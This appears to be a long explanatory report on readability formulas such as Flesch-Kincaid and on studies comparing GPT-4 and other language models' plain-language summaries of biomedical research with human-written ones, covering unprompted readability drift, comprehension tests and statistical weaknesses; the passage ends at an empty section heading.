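# Language Models, Lay Summaries and Readability Scores: Unprompted Drift and the Problem of Proxies

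## What is a lay summary, and what do readability formulas measure?

A lay summary, which many publishers call a plain language summary, is a short account of technical work for readers without training in the field. Most lay summaries cover medical or biological research. Goldsack, Scarton and colleagues (2024) write in *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2024 Shared Task* that a good one explains the background, the findings and their significance without much jargon. They intend it for patients and other members of the public, as well as doctors and researchers from neighbouring fields.

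Much of this writing is compulsory. The European Union requires a lay summary for every clinical trial. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health evidence, requires one for every review, and the two main state funders of British health research require one in every proposal, as Lang, King and colleagues note in *Jargon and Readability in Plain Language Summaries of Health Research* (2025). Researchers usually write the summaries themselves, as they do at the PLOS journals. At eLife, a life-science journal, editors write them in correspondence with the researchers, and these summaries are longer and more readable than those at PLOS. Language models now do some of the writing too. In BioLaySumm, a competition for software that writes lay summaries, 18 of the 53 teams in 2024 used large language models, up from 3 teams the year before.

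### Summarising and simplifying

*Making Knowledge Accessible* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) defines simplification as cutting specialised vocabulary and complex sentence structure while keeping the meaning the same. Lay summarisation also requires the writer to distil the content by choosing what to keep.

Cochrane's guidance for its writers, *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary* (Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes, 2022), turns the title of a review of "hydrosurgical debridement" for burns into a question about surgery "with a high-pressure water jet". Only the wording changes. The guidance also turns a title that names three classes of diabetes drug into a question about "different antidiabetic medicines". That version omits the names, so a reader who takes one of the drugs can no longer tell from the title that the review covers it.

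Most of the Cochrane guidance is about what to include and what to leave out. In 400 to 850 words, the writer must give two or three key messages, outline what the reviewers did and found, and state the main limitations of the evidence and how recent it is. The key messages should cover unwanted effects, and if the review has no data on them, the writer must say so. The writer must leave out confidence intervals and summary statistics, and usually any recommendation about whether to use the treatment. Any technical term in the key messages must be explained there, even if a later section explains it again, because some people will read only the key messages.

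### The formulas

A readability formula computes a score from countable properties of a text, called surface readability features. The score is often a US school grade, so 6 means sixth grade and a lower number means an easier text. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) surveyed 18 computational papers on plain language summaries and found that the Flesch-Kincaid grade level (FKGL) was the most popular measure of readability. The equations below come from *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025), except for Dale-Chall, which is the older and more common version given by Githinji and colleagues.

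| Formula | Equation | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| FKGL | 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59 | Words per sentence, syllables per word |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words) | The same two features; a higher score means easier text |
| SMOG | 1.043 × √(long words × 30 ÷ sentences) + 3.1291 | Words of three or more syllables, relative to the number of sentences |
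| Automated Readability Index | 4.71 × (characters ÷ words) + 0.5 × (words ÷ sentences) − 21.43 | Characters per word, words per sentence |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.0588 × (letters per 100 words) − 0.296 × (sentences per 100 words) − 15.8 | Letters per word, sentence length |
| Dale-Chall | 0.1579 × (% difficult words) + 0.0496 × (words ÷ sentences) + 3.6365 | Share of words missing from a list of familiar words, words per sentence |

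All six formulas use sentence length in some form. They differ mainly in how they treat words. Four use word length, measured in syllables or characters. Characters suited the machines of the time, and a typist with a modified typewriter could gather the counts for the Automated Readability Index while typing the page. SMOG counts only the long words in a sample of 30 sentences. Only Dale-Chall uses familiarity, treating a word as difficult if it is not on a list of 3,000 words that most American fourth-graders know. Belem and colleagues print a newer Dale-Chall equation that subtracts its two terms from 64, so a higher score means easier text. Two papers that both report "Dale-Chall" may therefore be using opposite scales.

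The school grades that readability formulas assign are based on data from schoolchildren and military recruits. Flesch (1948) and Dale and Chall (1948) based their formulas on children's scores on a standard set of school reading lessons. A US Air Force laboratory published Smith and Senter's *Automated Readability Index* (1967), and Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues developed FKGL for US Navy training manuals in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (1975).

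The Navy study also defined what an FKGL grade means. Kincaid and colleagues gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test. Each person then read nine of 18 passages from the manuals and tried to fill in every fifth word, which had been removed. A passage counted as tenth-grade material, for example, if half of the people who read at tenth-grade level could fill in at least 35% of its gaps. Earlier work had equated 35 to 40% on such a test with 75% on multiple-choice questions. The researchers then used regression to find the weights for sentence length and syllables that best predicted the passages' grades.

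### One sentence, cut in two

Here is an invented sentence about a drug trial:

> The drug reduced mortality among adults with severe sepsis within ninety days, but it also raised the risk of neutropenia at the higher dose.

It has 24 words. Thirteen of them have one syllable and nine have two, "mortality" has four and "neutropenia" has five, which makes 40 syllables. The FKGL is

0.39 × 24 + 11.8 × (40 ÷ 24) − 15.59 = 9.36 + 19.67 − 15.59 = 13.4,

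or about the first year of university. Now put a full stop in place of the comma:

> The drug reduced mortality among adults with severe sepsis within ninety days. But it raised the risk of neutropenia at the higher dose.

The words and syllables are the same, but there are two sentences of 12 words each:

0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × (40 ÷ 24) − 15.59 = 4.68 + 19.67 − 15.59 = 8.8.

The passage has dropped more than four and a half grades, but a reader who did not know what sepsis or neutropenia was still does not know. Splitting any 24-word sentence into two 12-word sentences lowers its FKGL by 4.68 grades, whatever words it contains.

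Some of the other formulas are just as sensitive. The Automated Readability Index falls from 13.3 to 7.3, and Flesch Reading Ease rises from 41.5 to 53.7. Coleman-Liau falls much less, from 11.4 to 10.2, and Dale-Chall by only 0.6 of a grade, because both depend mostly on the words.

Kincaid and colleagues knew about this weakness and remarked that a person rewriting a manual can easily cut sentences in two if the formula includes sentence length, while word length is much harder to manipulate mechanically. They kept sentence length because it improved the prediction. In one variant of the Flesch formula, word difficulty alone accounted for 41.6% of the variation in how hard the passages were, and adding sentence length raised that to 57.6%. They also considered readability formulas accurate only to within one grade, a margin far smaller than the drop in the example.

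A writer who followed the Cochrane rule would explain the two terms:

> The drug cut deaths within ninety days among adults with severe sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. But the higher dose raised the risk of neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells that fight infection.

This version has 38 words and 59 syllables in two sentences, which gives it an FKGL of 10.1. Its words are shorter on average than before, because "deaths" has replaced "mortality" and the explanations use mostly plain words. But the explanations also raise the average sentence length from 12 words to 19, so this version scores more than a grade worse than the one without explanations, even though a lay reader has a better chance of following it.

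### Proxy and target

The target of a lay summary is a reader who correctly understands the work. A readability score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that target, and Belem and colleagues use the same word for readability measures in general. The score is two steps removed from the target. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) describes word length and sentence length as heuristics for the complexity of the vocabulary and of the grammar. Vocabulary and grammar, in turn, are only part of what makes a text hard to understand, because a reader also needs background knowledge, which somebody has to supply.

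Such proxies can work tolerably well on texts that nobody has adjusted to improve their scores. In Navy manuals, the passages with long sentences and long words are probably more often about difficult subjects, and a regression will pick that up. This does not mean that shortening a passage's sentences makes it easier, because nobody in the study rewrote the passages and tested the readers again. Flesch had a different doubt about his own formula. In a 1948 passage that Gruteke Klein and colleagues quote, he conceded that children's results on school tests were a poor measure of how readable a text is to people in general. He would have preferred data on how easily adults read a passage and how much it interested them, but no such data existed. For lay summaries, the agreement between FKGL scores and readers' own judgments looks weak.

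The formulas also take only the summary as input, not the source text (the abstract or article it summarizes). Their scores therefore carry no information about faithfulness (whether the summary agrees with the source) or completeness (whether it keeps what its reader needs). In the example above, changing "reduced mortality" to "increased mortality" would reverse the finding without changing the FKGL.

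### Drift, and what to measure it against

Drift here means a shift in surface readability features that the prompt did not ask for. For example, a model has drifted if its user asked only for a lay summary and it wrote much shorter sentences than the comparison text, but not if the user asked for short sentences. Calling a shift drift does not imply that it is good or bad. Short sentences may be a sensible response to a request for a lay summary, and whether they help the reader is a separate question.

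Measuring a shift in readability requires a baseline. Researchers can compare a generated summary with the source text, a human-written reference summary of the same source, or a recommended reading level, and these comparisons can give different results.

Comparing a summary with its source text is the least demanding test. Scientific abstracts are dense, and any competent lay summary should score as easier than its source abstract, so a drop in FKGL mostly shows that the model attempted the task.

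A human reference summary is more informative because the person and the model had the same task. But the result depends on who wrote the references. The same generated text could look easy beside an author's summary from PLOS but ordinary beside an editor's summary from eLife. Human references can also be too hard to read. Lang and colleagues scored 1,241 lay summaries from reports funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, which advises researchers to keep sentences short and avoid jargon. The average Flesch Reading Ease was 39.0, in the band for undergraduate readers, and only 35 of the summaries (2.8%) reached 60, where "plain English" begins. A model that scored 50 would be 11 points above this human average but still 10 points below the threshold for plain English.

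The US National Institutes of Health and the American Medical Association advise writing patient materials at a sixth- to eighth-grade level, according to *Using artificial intelligence to expedite and enhance plain language summary abstract writing*. Comparing a text's score with a fixed level like this shows whether the text is easy enough to read, at least by the formula. On its own, the comparison cannot show whether a model writes differently from a person, because both may miss the level.

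Githinji and colleagues had two language models, Mistral-Small 3 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B, rewrite biomedical abstracts that people had already rewritten. The prompt told the models to simplify, to split complex sentences and not to summarise, so the result is not drift. The human versions averaged an FKGL of 12.7, Mistral's 11.8 and Qwen's 11.5. The models' texts were therefore about one grade easier than the human versions, but still at least three grades harder than the recommended level.

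The choice of formula mattered as much as the choice of comparison. The models' texts scored a grade easier than the human ones on FKGL but almost three grades harder on Dale-Chall, where the human versions averaged 9.4 and both models averaged above 12. Sentence length accounts for the models' advantage on FKGL. Their sentences averaged a little over 20 words, compared with a little over 23 for the human ones. FKGL adds 0.39 of a grade for each extra word in the average sentence, so a three-word difference lowers the score by about 1.2 grades, which is at least the whole gap.

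## What did the study that reported unprompted drift find?

*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, May 2025) compared GPT-4's lay summaries with human-written summaries of the same papers. GPT-4's summaries scored as easier on three readability formulas, even when the prompt had not asked for short sentences or simple words, but readers answered questions about them less accurately. The study was mainly about comprehension and reports the drift in readability scores as a side result, in a single paragraph.

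### The summaries and the prompts

The human summaries came from CELLS, a collection of about 63,000 biomedical abstracts paired with lay summaries by the papers' authors or other experts. Guo and colleagues drew 50 pairs at random and had GPT-4 write six lay summaries of each abstract. They capped GPT-4's output at the length of the longest human summary in the sample.

Every prompt told GPT-4 to imagine being a skilled scientific writer who had to summarise an abstract "in plain language". It then told the model to read the abstract carefully and rewrite it as a plain language summary that met certain criteria. Only the criteria changed:

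| Version | What the criteria asked for | Did they ask for simple words and concise sentences? |
|---|---|---|
| No criterion | Nothing further | No |
| Informativeness | The methods, main findings and conclusions, with no critical detail missing and nothing invented | No |
| Coherence | A logical order, preferably that of the abstract | No |
| Faithfulness | Agreement with the facts in the abstract | No |
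| Simplification | Simple vocabulary, concise sentences, little jargon, and background information where it would help | Yes |
| All criteria | All of the above | Yes |

Only the first four versions can show drift.

A request for "plain language" is arguably in part a request for short sentences, since most advice on plain language recommends them. But a writer could also follow it by explaining terms, which lengthened the sentences in the sepsis example.

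### Which features moved?

Guo and colleagues scored the texts with FKGL, SMOG and the Automated Readability Index. All six GPT-4 versions were significantly easier to read than the human summaries on all three. These 18 results are far from independent, because the six versions share a model and a set of abstracts, and the three formulas all depend on sentence length.

The researchers also measured word familiarity as the share of words that are among the 1,000 most common in English. On this measure, GPT-4's summaries did not differ significantly from the human ones. GPT-4's summaries were longer and used more distinct words, but the readability formulas don't use either property.

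These results suggest shorter sentences, shorter words or both, but not more common words. A word can be short and rare, like "sepsis", or long and common, like "government", so average word length can fall while familiarity stays the same. Guo and colleagues did not report words per sentence or syllables per word, and the scores from the three formulas are not enough to tell whether the sentences, the words or both were shorter. Suppose the human summaries averaged 25 words per sentence and one word in five had three or more syllables. Cutting the sentences to 20 words, with the same mix of words, would lower FKGL by 1.95 grades, the Automated Readability Index by 2.5 and SMOG by about 1.3. Keeping the 25-word sentences but cutting the average word by 0.17 syllables would lower FKGL by about the same amount, and would normally lower the other two scores too.

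Coleman-Liau would have helped, because it depends mostly on word length. Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2022) used it in *Retrieval Augmentation of Large Language Models for Lay Language Generation*, the paper that introduced CELLS, and found that generated background passages scored as easier to read than expert-written ones. This hints that word length changes too. But most of the models they compared were versions of BART, an older model that the researchers had trained on human lay summaries. A later revision added GPT-4 and Llama 2, with prompts such as "Summarize in plain language", but the researchers describe these two models' scores only as consistently good.

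The familiarity result is weak evidence that GPT-4 and the human writers used equally familiar words. The chart's scale runs from 0 to 2.5, which does not fit the share of words that are among the 1,000 most common. A share cannot exceed 1, and 2.5% would be far too low, because those words make up a large part of any English text. The chart may instead show what the CELLS paper called "word familiarity", the average inverse document frequency, which is higher for rarer words and would suit the scale better. Whichever measure the chart shows, the scientific abstracts did not differ significantly from the human lay summaries on it either. A measure that does not separate abstracts from lay summaries could also miss a difference between GPT-4 and human writers.

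### What the readers did

Guo and colleagues recruited 150 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them a dollar per summary. They excluded anyone who had medical training or had taken graduate-level biology. The workers' average age was 37, and three quarters had at least a bachelor's degree.

A worker read one summary and answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and main results while the summary was still on the screen. The worker then rated the summary's simplicity and coherence from 1 to 5 and answered an attention-check question. The summary then disappeared, and the worker wrote down as much of it as possible from memory. Finally, the summary reappeared next to the original abstract, and the worker rated how much of the abstract's content it captured, how accurate it was and whether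 it added useful background.

Five workers judged each summary, which produced 1,750 sets of answers, or annotations, of which 1,346 were complete. The researchers also made a stricter subset of 459, which left out workers who failed the attention check or whose working time fell outside the middle half. This time rule removed the slowest quarter as well as the fastest, although people who took longer tended to score better. The comparisons between versions use all 1,346 complete annotations, including those from workers who failed the attention check.

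Readers rated the GPT-4 summaries much like the human ones. No GPT-4 version scored significantly higher than the human summaries on any quality, and the only one that scored significantly lower was the version written for informativeness, which readers thought lacked background. The version that GPT-4 was prompted to make simple received the lowest simplicity ratings of all, but this may be noise. Its ratings were not significantly below those of the human summaries, and Guo and colleagues did not report tests of the GPT-4 versions against one another.

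The multiple-choice questions did separate them. Workers answered significantly more accurately after reading a human summary than after reading a GPT-4 one.

Recall showed no such gap. Some GPT-4 versions scored slightly higher than the human summaries, but not significantly. Guo and colleagues write in their discussion that both accuracy and recall showed significantly better understanding of the human summaries, but their own results contradict this for recall. The recall measure was also crude. It counted the words that a worker's answer shared with the summary, so a worker who remembered everything but put it in other words would have scored badly.

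### How far to trust the comprehension gap

Llama 3, a model from Meta, wrote the questions because the researchers worried that GPT-4 might favour its own text, and people then reviewed them. The questions were the same for all seven versions of an abstract. It matters a great deal whether Llama 3 worked from the abstract or from the human summary, but Guo and colleagues do not specify which.

If Llama 3 worked from the human summary, that summary always contained the answers. GPT-4 saw only the abstract and may have had no way to include them. Human writers do add material. Guo, Qiu and colleagues had two annotators check 250 passages from CELLS that an algorithm had picked as likely to contain added explanation, and 62.8% of them included information from outside the abstract. Because the summary was still on the screen, the questions would partly have tested whether it contained the answer.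 If Llama 3 worked from the abstract, the bias probably favors GPT-4, which would have had all the relevant material, whereas a human author might have skipped the methods entirely. The human advantage would then be more impressive.

The human summaries were also the shortest texts in the study, so their answers may simply have been quicker to find.

Some of the workers were probably not reading very carefully. By the published counts, they averaged 54% correct with the summary in view. In 134 annotations the worker claimed to be an expert on the topic, although the researchers had screened for people without medical training, and in 69 of those the worker got all three questions wrong. Careless answers usually obscure a difference between groups and rarely create one, but they could have created one here if careless workers happened to cluster in some versions. The design may have allowed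 that. The researchers assigned each worker at random to one of seven batches, and they write that each participant evaluated "only one version". If each batch held a single version, then a separate group of about 20 people read the human summaries, and a few careless members in any group could have shifted its average. If the phrase means only that nobody saw two versions of the same abstract, such clustering is much less of a concern.

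### What predicted comprehension

Guo and colleagues next looked for measures that predict a reader's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They used mixed-effects regressions, which give each reader and each abstract a separate baseline, so that an unusually good reader or a difficult topic distorts the estimate less. They tested each measure separately and scaled it so that one unit is one standard deviation.

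All five readers' own ratings predicted accuracy in the stricter subset. Perceived faithfulness had the largest coefficient (0.048), followed by background (0.045), and simplicity had the smallest (0.037). If the accuracy scale ran from 0 to 1, a faithfulness rating one standard deviation higher went with almost five percentage points more accuracy. The differences between the five coefficients are well within their margins of error, so the ranking means little.

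This link between ratings and comprehension is compatible with the finding that GPT-4's summaries earned similar ratings but lower accuracy. Individual readers who understood more may have given higher ratings, even though the average rating was about the same for both kinds of summary. The order of the tasks may also have contributed, since workers rated the summary after answering the questions, and those who had struggled might have marked it down. The link is not settled, because *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation between ratings and comprehension.

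The researchers then tested ten automatic metrics. The table gives the coefficient for each, with an asterisk where Guo and colleagues marked it as significant.

| Metric | What it measures | Stricter subset (459) | All annotations (1,346) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAEval | Whether software can find answers from the human summary in the text | 0.039* | 0.040* |
| Coherence (topic) | How well each sentence fits the overall topic | 0.033 | 0.024* |
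| Coherence (chain) | The same, taking earlier sentences into account | 0.032 | 0.034* |
| GPT-PPL | How unpredictable the text is to a language model | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| BERTScore | Similarity in meaning to the human summary | 0.011 | 0.028* |
| BLEU | Word sequences shared with the human summary | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| LENS | A trained prediction of how people would rate a simplification | 0.006 | 0.008 |
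| ROUGE | Overlap with the human summary, with an emphasis on coverage | −0.001 | 0.017* |
| METEOR | Overlap that also counts synonyms and word stems | −0.010 | 0.016* |
| SARI | Words added, deleted and kept, compared with the abstract and the human summary | −0.016 | −0.003 |

Only QAEval was significant in the stricter subset, a result the researchers stress. The two coherence metrics narrowly missed significance, with p-values of 0.053. On the full set of 1,346 annotations, Guo and colleagues marked six metrics as significant, although METEOR's adjusted p-value of 0.057 is above their threshold of 0.05. The claim that only one metric predicts comprehension therefore depends on which set of annotations is used, though QAEval ranks first in both.

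QAEval may have succeeded because it closely resembled the readers' comprehension test. It draws questions from the human summary and checks whether a text contains the answers, and Llama 3 may also have written the readers' questions from the same summary.

GPT-PPL is more relevant to readability. *Making Health Knowledge Accessible Through Personalized Language Processing* (Guo, 2024) describes earlier experiments that gradually replaced passages with simpler versions and tracked a range of existing metrics. Only GPT-PPL responded to the simplification. In the 2025 study, it had no detectable relation to what readers understood, so a metric can respond to simpler text without predicting comprehension.

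None of the ten metrics is a readability formula. Guo and colleagues scored the summaries with FKGL and tested readers on them, but did not report a regression of comprehension on FKGL. Readers gave worse answers about the group of summaries with easier scores, but the two groups differed in many other ways. The study does not estimate whether, among the GPT-4 summaries, a lower grade level went with better or worse understanding.

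### Does GPT-4 "implicitly optimize" for readability?

Guo and colleagues conclude from the text scores that language models "may implicitly optimize for surface-level readability features during generation". They are right to say "may", because they found a difference between two sets of texts, and the human set could explain it.

A random sample of 50 pairs from CELLS would contain about 20 from PNAS, a general science journal, about 25 from five PLOS journals and about four from Cochrane reviews. At PNAS the lay summary is a "Significance Statement", which explains why the work matters, and PNAS (2020) wants its papers to be intelligible to "a broad scientific audience". PLOS Computational Biology asks in its *Submission Guidelines* for 150 to 200 non-technical words that both scientists and non-scientists can follow. Researchers therefore wrote much of the human baseline at least partly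 for other researchers. In the study's sample, the human summaries did not score significantly easier than the abstracts.

If the words "plain language" lead GPT-4 to write for the general public, its sentences will probably be shorter than those in a Significance Statement because the intended reader is different. That would still count as drift relative to CELLS, but the drift might shrink or disappear in a comparison with summaries for patients. It would also be weak evidence of any general tendency to optimize for readability scores.

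The significance tests raise a separate problem. The caption for the readability results gives a sample size of 1,346, which is the number of annotations. But there were only 50 summaries of each kind, and a summary has the same FKGL however many people read it. If each summary entered the test once per annotation, it was counted about 3.85 times on average. Repeating data this way multiplies the t statistic by roughly the square root of the number of copies, here about 2, so a non-significant t of 1.2 would become a significant 2.4. The problem does not arise if the researchers used one score per summary, but they do not specify. The accuracy comparison has a similar weakness, because several workers answered questions on each summary and the average worker contributed about nine annotations. The mixed-effects regressions allow for this repetition, but Guo and colleagues used them only for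 the predictors, and compared the human summaries with GPT-4's by t-test.

All six versions moved in the same direction on all three formulas, which makes a pure fluke less likely but does not show that other models behave the same way. The researchers used one model, GPT-4, which is now several generations old. They ran it at its default settings and generated one summary per abstract with each prompt.

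The design also lacks two comparisons that would test whether the shift happens "implicitly". The first would use a prompt that asks for a summary without mentioning plain language, to show how much of the shift comes from that phrase. The second would compare the simplification version directly with the version with no criterion. If an explicit request for simple words and concise sentences barely changed the scores, that would suggest GPT-4 was already writing that way by default. The texts for the second comparison exist, but Guo and colleagues report only comparisons with the human summaries.

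"Optimize" is the least supported word in the claim. The study measures finished text and contains no evidence about GPT-4's training or any objective the model might have. GPT-4 could get the same scores by imitating the many health pages that people have written for the public. The study supports a narrower claim, with some doubt about the statistics. Under four prompts that did not ask for short sentences or simple words, GPT-4 wrote lay summaries that scored as easier to read than those in CELLS.

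The study still seems to be a preprint. Chan and colleagues, who include Guo, cited it as one in May 2026 and described its main result cautiously, writing that generated summaries "may lead to worse reader comprehension". In their own trial, readers understood more when they questioned a chatbot and then read a summary that GPT-5.2 had tailored to their questions than when they read expert-written summaries.

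## Does the same drift appear with other models, prompts and tasks?

GPT-4's lay summaries also scored as easier than human ones in two other studies whose prompts set no reading level and did not ask for short sentences. The pattern does not hold for every model or task. Five other models, asked to summarise papers for experts, wrote harder text than people did. Chatbots that answer patients' questions usually write well above the sixth-grade level. Where scores improved, the cause was more common words in one study, shorter words in another and shorter sentences in a third.

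The wording of the prompt decides which of these results can count as drift.

### GPT-4 and the PNAS authors

About eight months before Guo and colleagues reported their result, *From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared GPT-4 with the researchers who write the significance statements in PNAS. It used three measures. The first was the share of common words, defined as those in the everyday-English dictionary of LIWC, a word-counting program. The second was Flesch Reading Ease. The third was an index of "analytic" style, which is high for formal prose with many articles and prepositions and low for prose with many pronouns and adverbs.

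Markowitz first compared the human-written texts from 34,584 papers and found that the significance statements, which researchers write for outsiders, were only slightly simpler than the abstracts. The difference in their use of common words had an effect size (Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.29, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. For Flesch Reading Ease, which is calculated from sentence and word length, the effect size was 0.04, with averages of 13.0 for the statements and 12.5 for the abstracts.

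GPT-4 then wrote statements for 800 of the abstracts, chosen at random. The prompt specified at most 120 words, understandable to a scientist from another field, with no numbers, measurements or acronyms unless necessary. It did not mention plain language, common words or short sentences. In that respect, it is a cleaner test for drift than the prompts of Guo and colleagues, which all specified "plain language".

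| Measure | GPT-4 | PNAS authors | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 75.5% | 69.8% | 0.87 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 17.6 | 12.9 | 0.37 |
| Analytic style | 92.7 | 92.3 | 0.06 (not significant) |

The gap in common words is about seven extra dictionary words in a 120-word statement. The Flesch gap is modest. Cutting either 4.7 words from the average sentence or 0.06 syllables from the average word would produce it. GPT-4's average Flesch score of 17.6 means the text is very hard to read, and it is more than 20 points below the British health research summaries that Lang and colleagues scored.

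GPT-4 and the authors had nearly the same instructions, since Markowitz took the prompt from the journal's description of what a significance statement should contain. But the authors knew the whole study, while GPT-4 saw only the abstract. The authors were also free to ignore the guidance, which includes a rule against acronyms. Acronyms rarely appear in a dictionary of everyday words, so a writer who follows the rule will score higher on common words than one who doesn't. Part of the study's largest effect may therefore come from GPT-4 following a rule that many authors neglected, rather than from drift.

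The result for common words conflicts with that of Guo and colleagues, who found no significant difference in word familiarity, even though about 40% of their human summaries probably also came from PNAS. Their sample of 50 summaries of each kind was small, but almost certainly large enough to detect an effect of 0.87. The rule about acronyms or their doubtful measure of familiarity could explain the conflict.

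### What readers made of the PNAS summaries

Markowitz also ran two experiments with readers, using the pairs of texts that differed most in their use of common words. In the first, 274 people each read three summaries drawn from five pairs, some by GPT-4 and some by the authors. They rated GPT-4's summaries about 1.5 points clearer on a seven-point scale. They also judged the scientist behind a GPT-4 summary more credible (4.72 against 4.47) and more trustworthy (4.70 against 4.42), but slightly less intelligent (5.00 against 5.15). They were more inclined to think a human had written GPT-4's summaries than the authors' own.

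The second experiment had 250 people and 20 pairs. Participants again found GPT-4's summaries clearer, but the differences in credibility and trustworthiness were no longer significant. After each summary, they answered one multiple-choice question, which Google's Gemini had written from both versions so that either would contain the answer. This avoids the main worry about the questions in the study by Guo and colleagues. Readers of the GPT-4 versions did slightly better, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.112). The published averages are probably log-odds. If so, readers answered about 65% of questions correctly with the GPT-4 versions and 60% with the others.

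On the next page, where they could no longer see the summary, participants described the research in their own words. GPT-4 and GPT-4o graded these descriptions for accuracy without knowing which version each person had read. The average score was 0.92 for readers of GPT-4's text and 0.72 for readers of the authors' text. This difference was highly significant, and the study's claim of better comprehension is based mainly on it. But the graders and the model that wrote one of the versions were all from OpenAI, so the graders could have favoured wording close to their own even without knowing its source.

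The experiment also used only the 20 most extreme of 800 pairs, so it shows what can happen when GPT-4's wording is far more common than the author's. The benefit may be smaller or absent for a typical pair. Markowitz suggests this is true of the ratings, where the benefit weakened when the number of pairs rose from five to 20.

### A simple prompt and an extended one

In *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research*, Rinderknecht (2025) directly compared a plain request for a lay summary with a request that also demanded a good readability score, a comparison Guo and colleagues did not report. Rinderknecht took 204 prostate cancer articles from the journal *Cancers*, which requires a lay summary with every paper, and had ChatGPT-4 write two new summaries of each.

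The simple prompt repeated the journal's guidelines for authors. It asked for one paragraph "in layman's terms" of no more than 150 words, with few abbreviations and no references, and ended with a request for lay language suited to the general public. The extended prompt was the same, except that it also told ChatGPT-4 to aim for the highest possible Flesch score and to write at a sixth-grade level.

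| Median | Authors | Simple prompt | Extended prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 22 | 22 | 20 |
| Syllables per word | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Complex words | 27% | 19% | 14% |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 20 | 36 | 47 |
| FKGL | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Coleman-Liau | 18 | 17 | 15 |

The simple prompt produced drift of about two grades on FKGL because ChatGPT-4 used fewer long words, while its sentences stayed as long as the authors'. With sentence length unchanged, a 16-point rise in Flesch Reading Ease requires words to average 0.19 fewer syllables, which is consistent with the rounded medians.

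Asking outright for a better score lowered FKGL by another two grades, about as much as it had fallen without the request. Most of the second shift also came from shorter words. The extended prompt's Flesch score was 27 points higher than the authors', and only about two of those points came from sentences being two words shorter. The result was still six grades above the level the prompt specified.

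ChatGPT-4's summaries scored as easier to read than the authors' and were not rated less accurate. No lay readers took part, but two clinical experts, who did not know who had written each summary, compared it with its abstract. They gave full marks to between 79% and 82% of ChatGPT-4's summaries under either prompt, and to 71% and 62% of the authors'.

All of this evidence comes from GPT-4 and closely related models. Other models write at different levels when given the same request. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Zero-shot Lay Summarisation in Biomedicine and Beyond*, Goldsack, Scarton and Lin (2025) asked five openly available models for a summary "suitable for non-experts" of each of 241 eLife articles. The average FKGL ranged from 10.4 for Llama 3 70B to 14.1 for Mistral 7B and Mixtral. On a set of papers about language technology, the three larger models stayed within about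 a quarter of a grade of their eLife scores, so the choice of model mattered more than the field of research.

A longer procedure in the same study did not make the summaries easier to read overall. The models first answered questions that eLife asks its authors, then wrote the summary using guidelines on length, language and structure. Llama 3's eLife summaries rose from grade 10.4 to 12.0, DBRX's rose by 0.8 grades, and the other models' changed by half a grade or less. The study gives no readability scores for eLife's human-written digests, so it cannot show whether any of these models drifted relative to human writers.

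### When the prompt asks for easier text

Explicit requests for simple text lower the scores more reliably, although models follow them to different degrees. In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Model Chatbots*, Mondal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave six chatbots the titles and abstracts of 30 papers and asked for plain language at a sixth- to eighth-grade level. The human summaries, all published before ChatGPT existed, had an average FKGL of 15.1. The chatbots' averages ranged from 7.4 for Gemini to 12.9 for Perplexity, and only Gemini's was within the requested range.

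Given the same instruction, Copilot and Perplexity reached their readability scores in different ways. Copilot mainly shortened its sentences, which averaged 12.4 words against 19.9 in the human summaries, while its words were only slightly shorter (1.85 syllables against 1.95). Perplexity's sentences were about as long as the human ones, at 19.8 words, but its words averaged only 1.76 syllables.

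Krenn, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, reviewed 31 studies in which language models simplified existing leaflets and web pages for patients. The models usually improved the readability scores but often missed the researchers' target grade, especially when it was low.

The comparison by Githinji and colleagues belongs with these prompted results. Mistral and Qwen scored better than human writers on FKGL, SMOG, the Automated Readability Index and Flesch Reading Ease. They did not score better on Dale-Chall, and they scored worse on Gunning Fog, which combines sentence length with the share of complex words.

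All four better scores came from the models' shorter sentences. The models' words were no shorter than the human writers', since working backwards from FKGL gives between 1.62 and 1.65 syllables per word for Mistral, Qwen and the human writers. The models did little sentence splitting, despite being instructed to do it. Mistral wrote only 5% more sentences than the source abstracts, while the human writers wrote 18% more. Mistral's sentences were shorter mainly because it used 17% fewer words than the source, despite being instructed not to summarise. The human versions were 9% longer than the source.

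Whether the models used commoner words is impossible to tell from the published figures, which contradict each other. Githinji and colleagues report that difficult words made up 60.6% of the human text and 48.4% of Mistral's, which would make Mistral's vocabulary easier. But the Dale-Chall formula depends mostly on that percentage, and the human score was 9.4. With sentences of 23.4 words, the share of difficult words behind that score must be

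(9.40 − 3.6365 − 0.0496 × 23.39) ÷ 0.1579 = 29%,

less than half of the reported figure. A share of 60.6% would have produced a Dale-Chall score of 14.4, worse than either model's. Mistral's figures do agree with each other, since 48.4% gives a score of 12.3, as reported. The human figure may be a count of difficult words that ended up in a column of percentages, because 29% of a 208-word text is about 60 words. If so, the human writers used far fewer difficult words than Mistral, and the claim that the models reduced jargon more than people did is wrong.

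The human and model averages also do not cover exactly the same abstracts. There were 748 human versions, but Mistral returned usable output for only 606 of those abstracts, and Qwen for 569 or 443 depending on its settings. If the models failed more often on awkward abstracts, their averages would look a little better than they should.

### Summaries for experts

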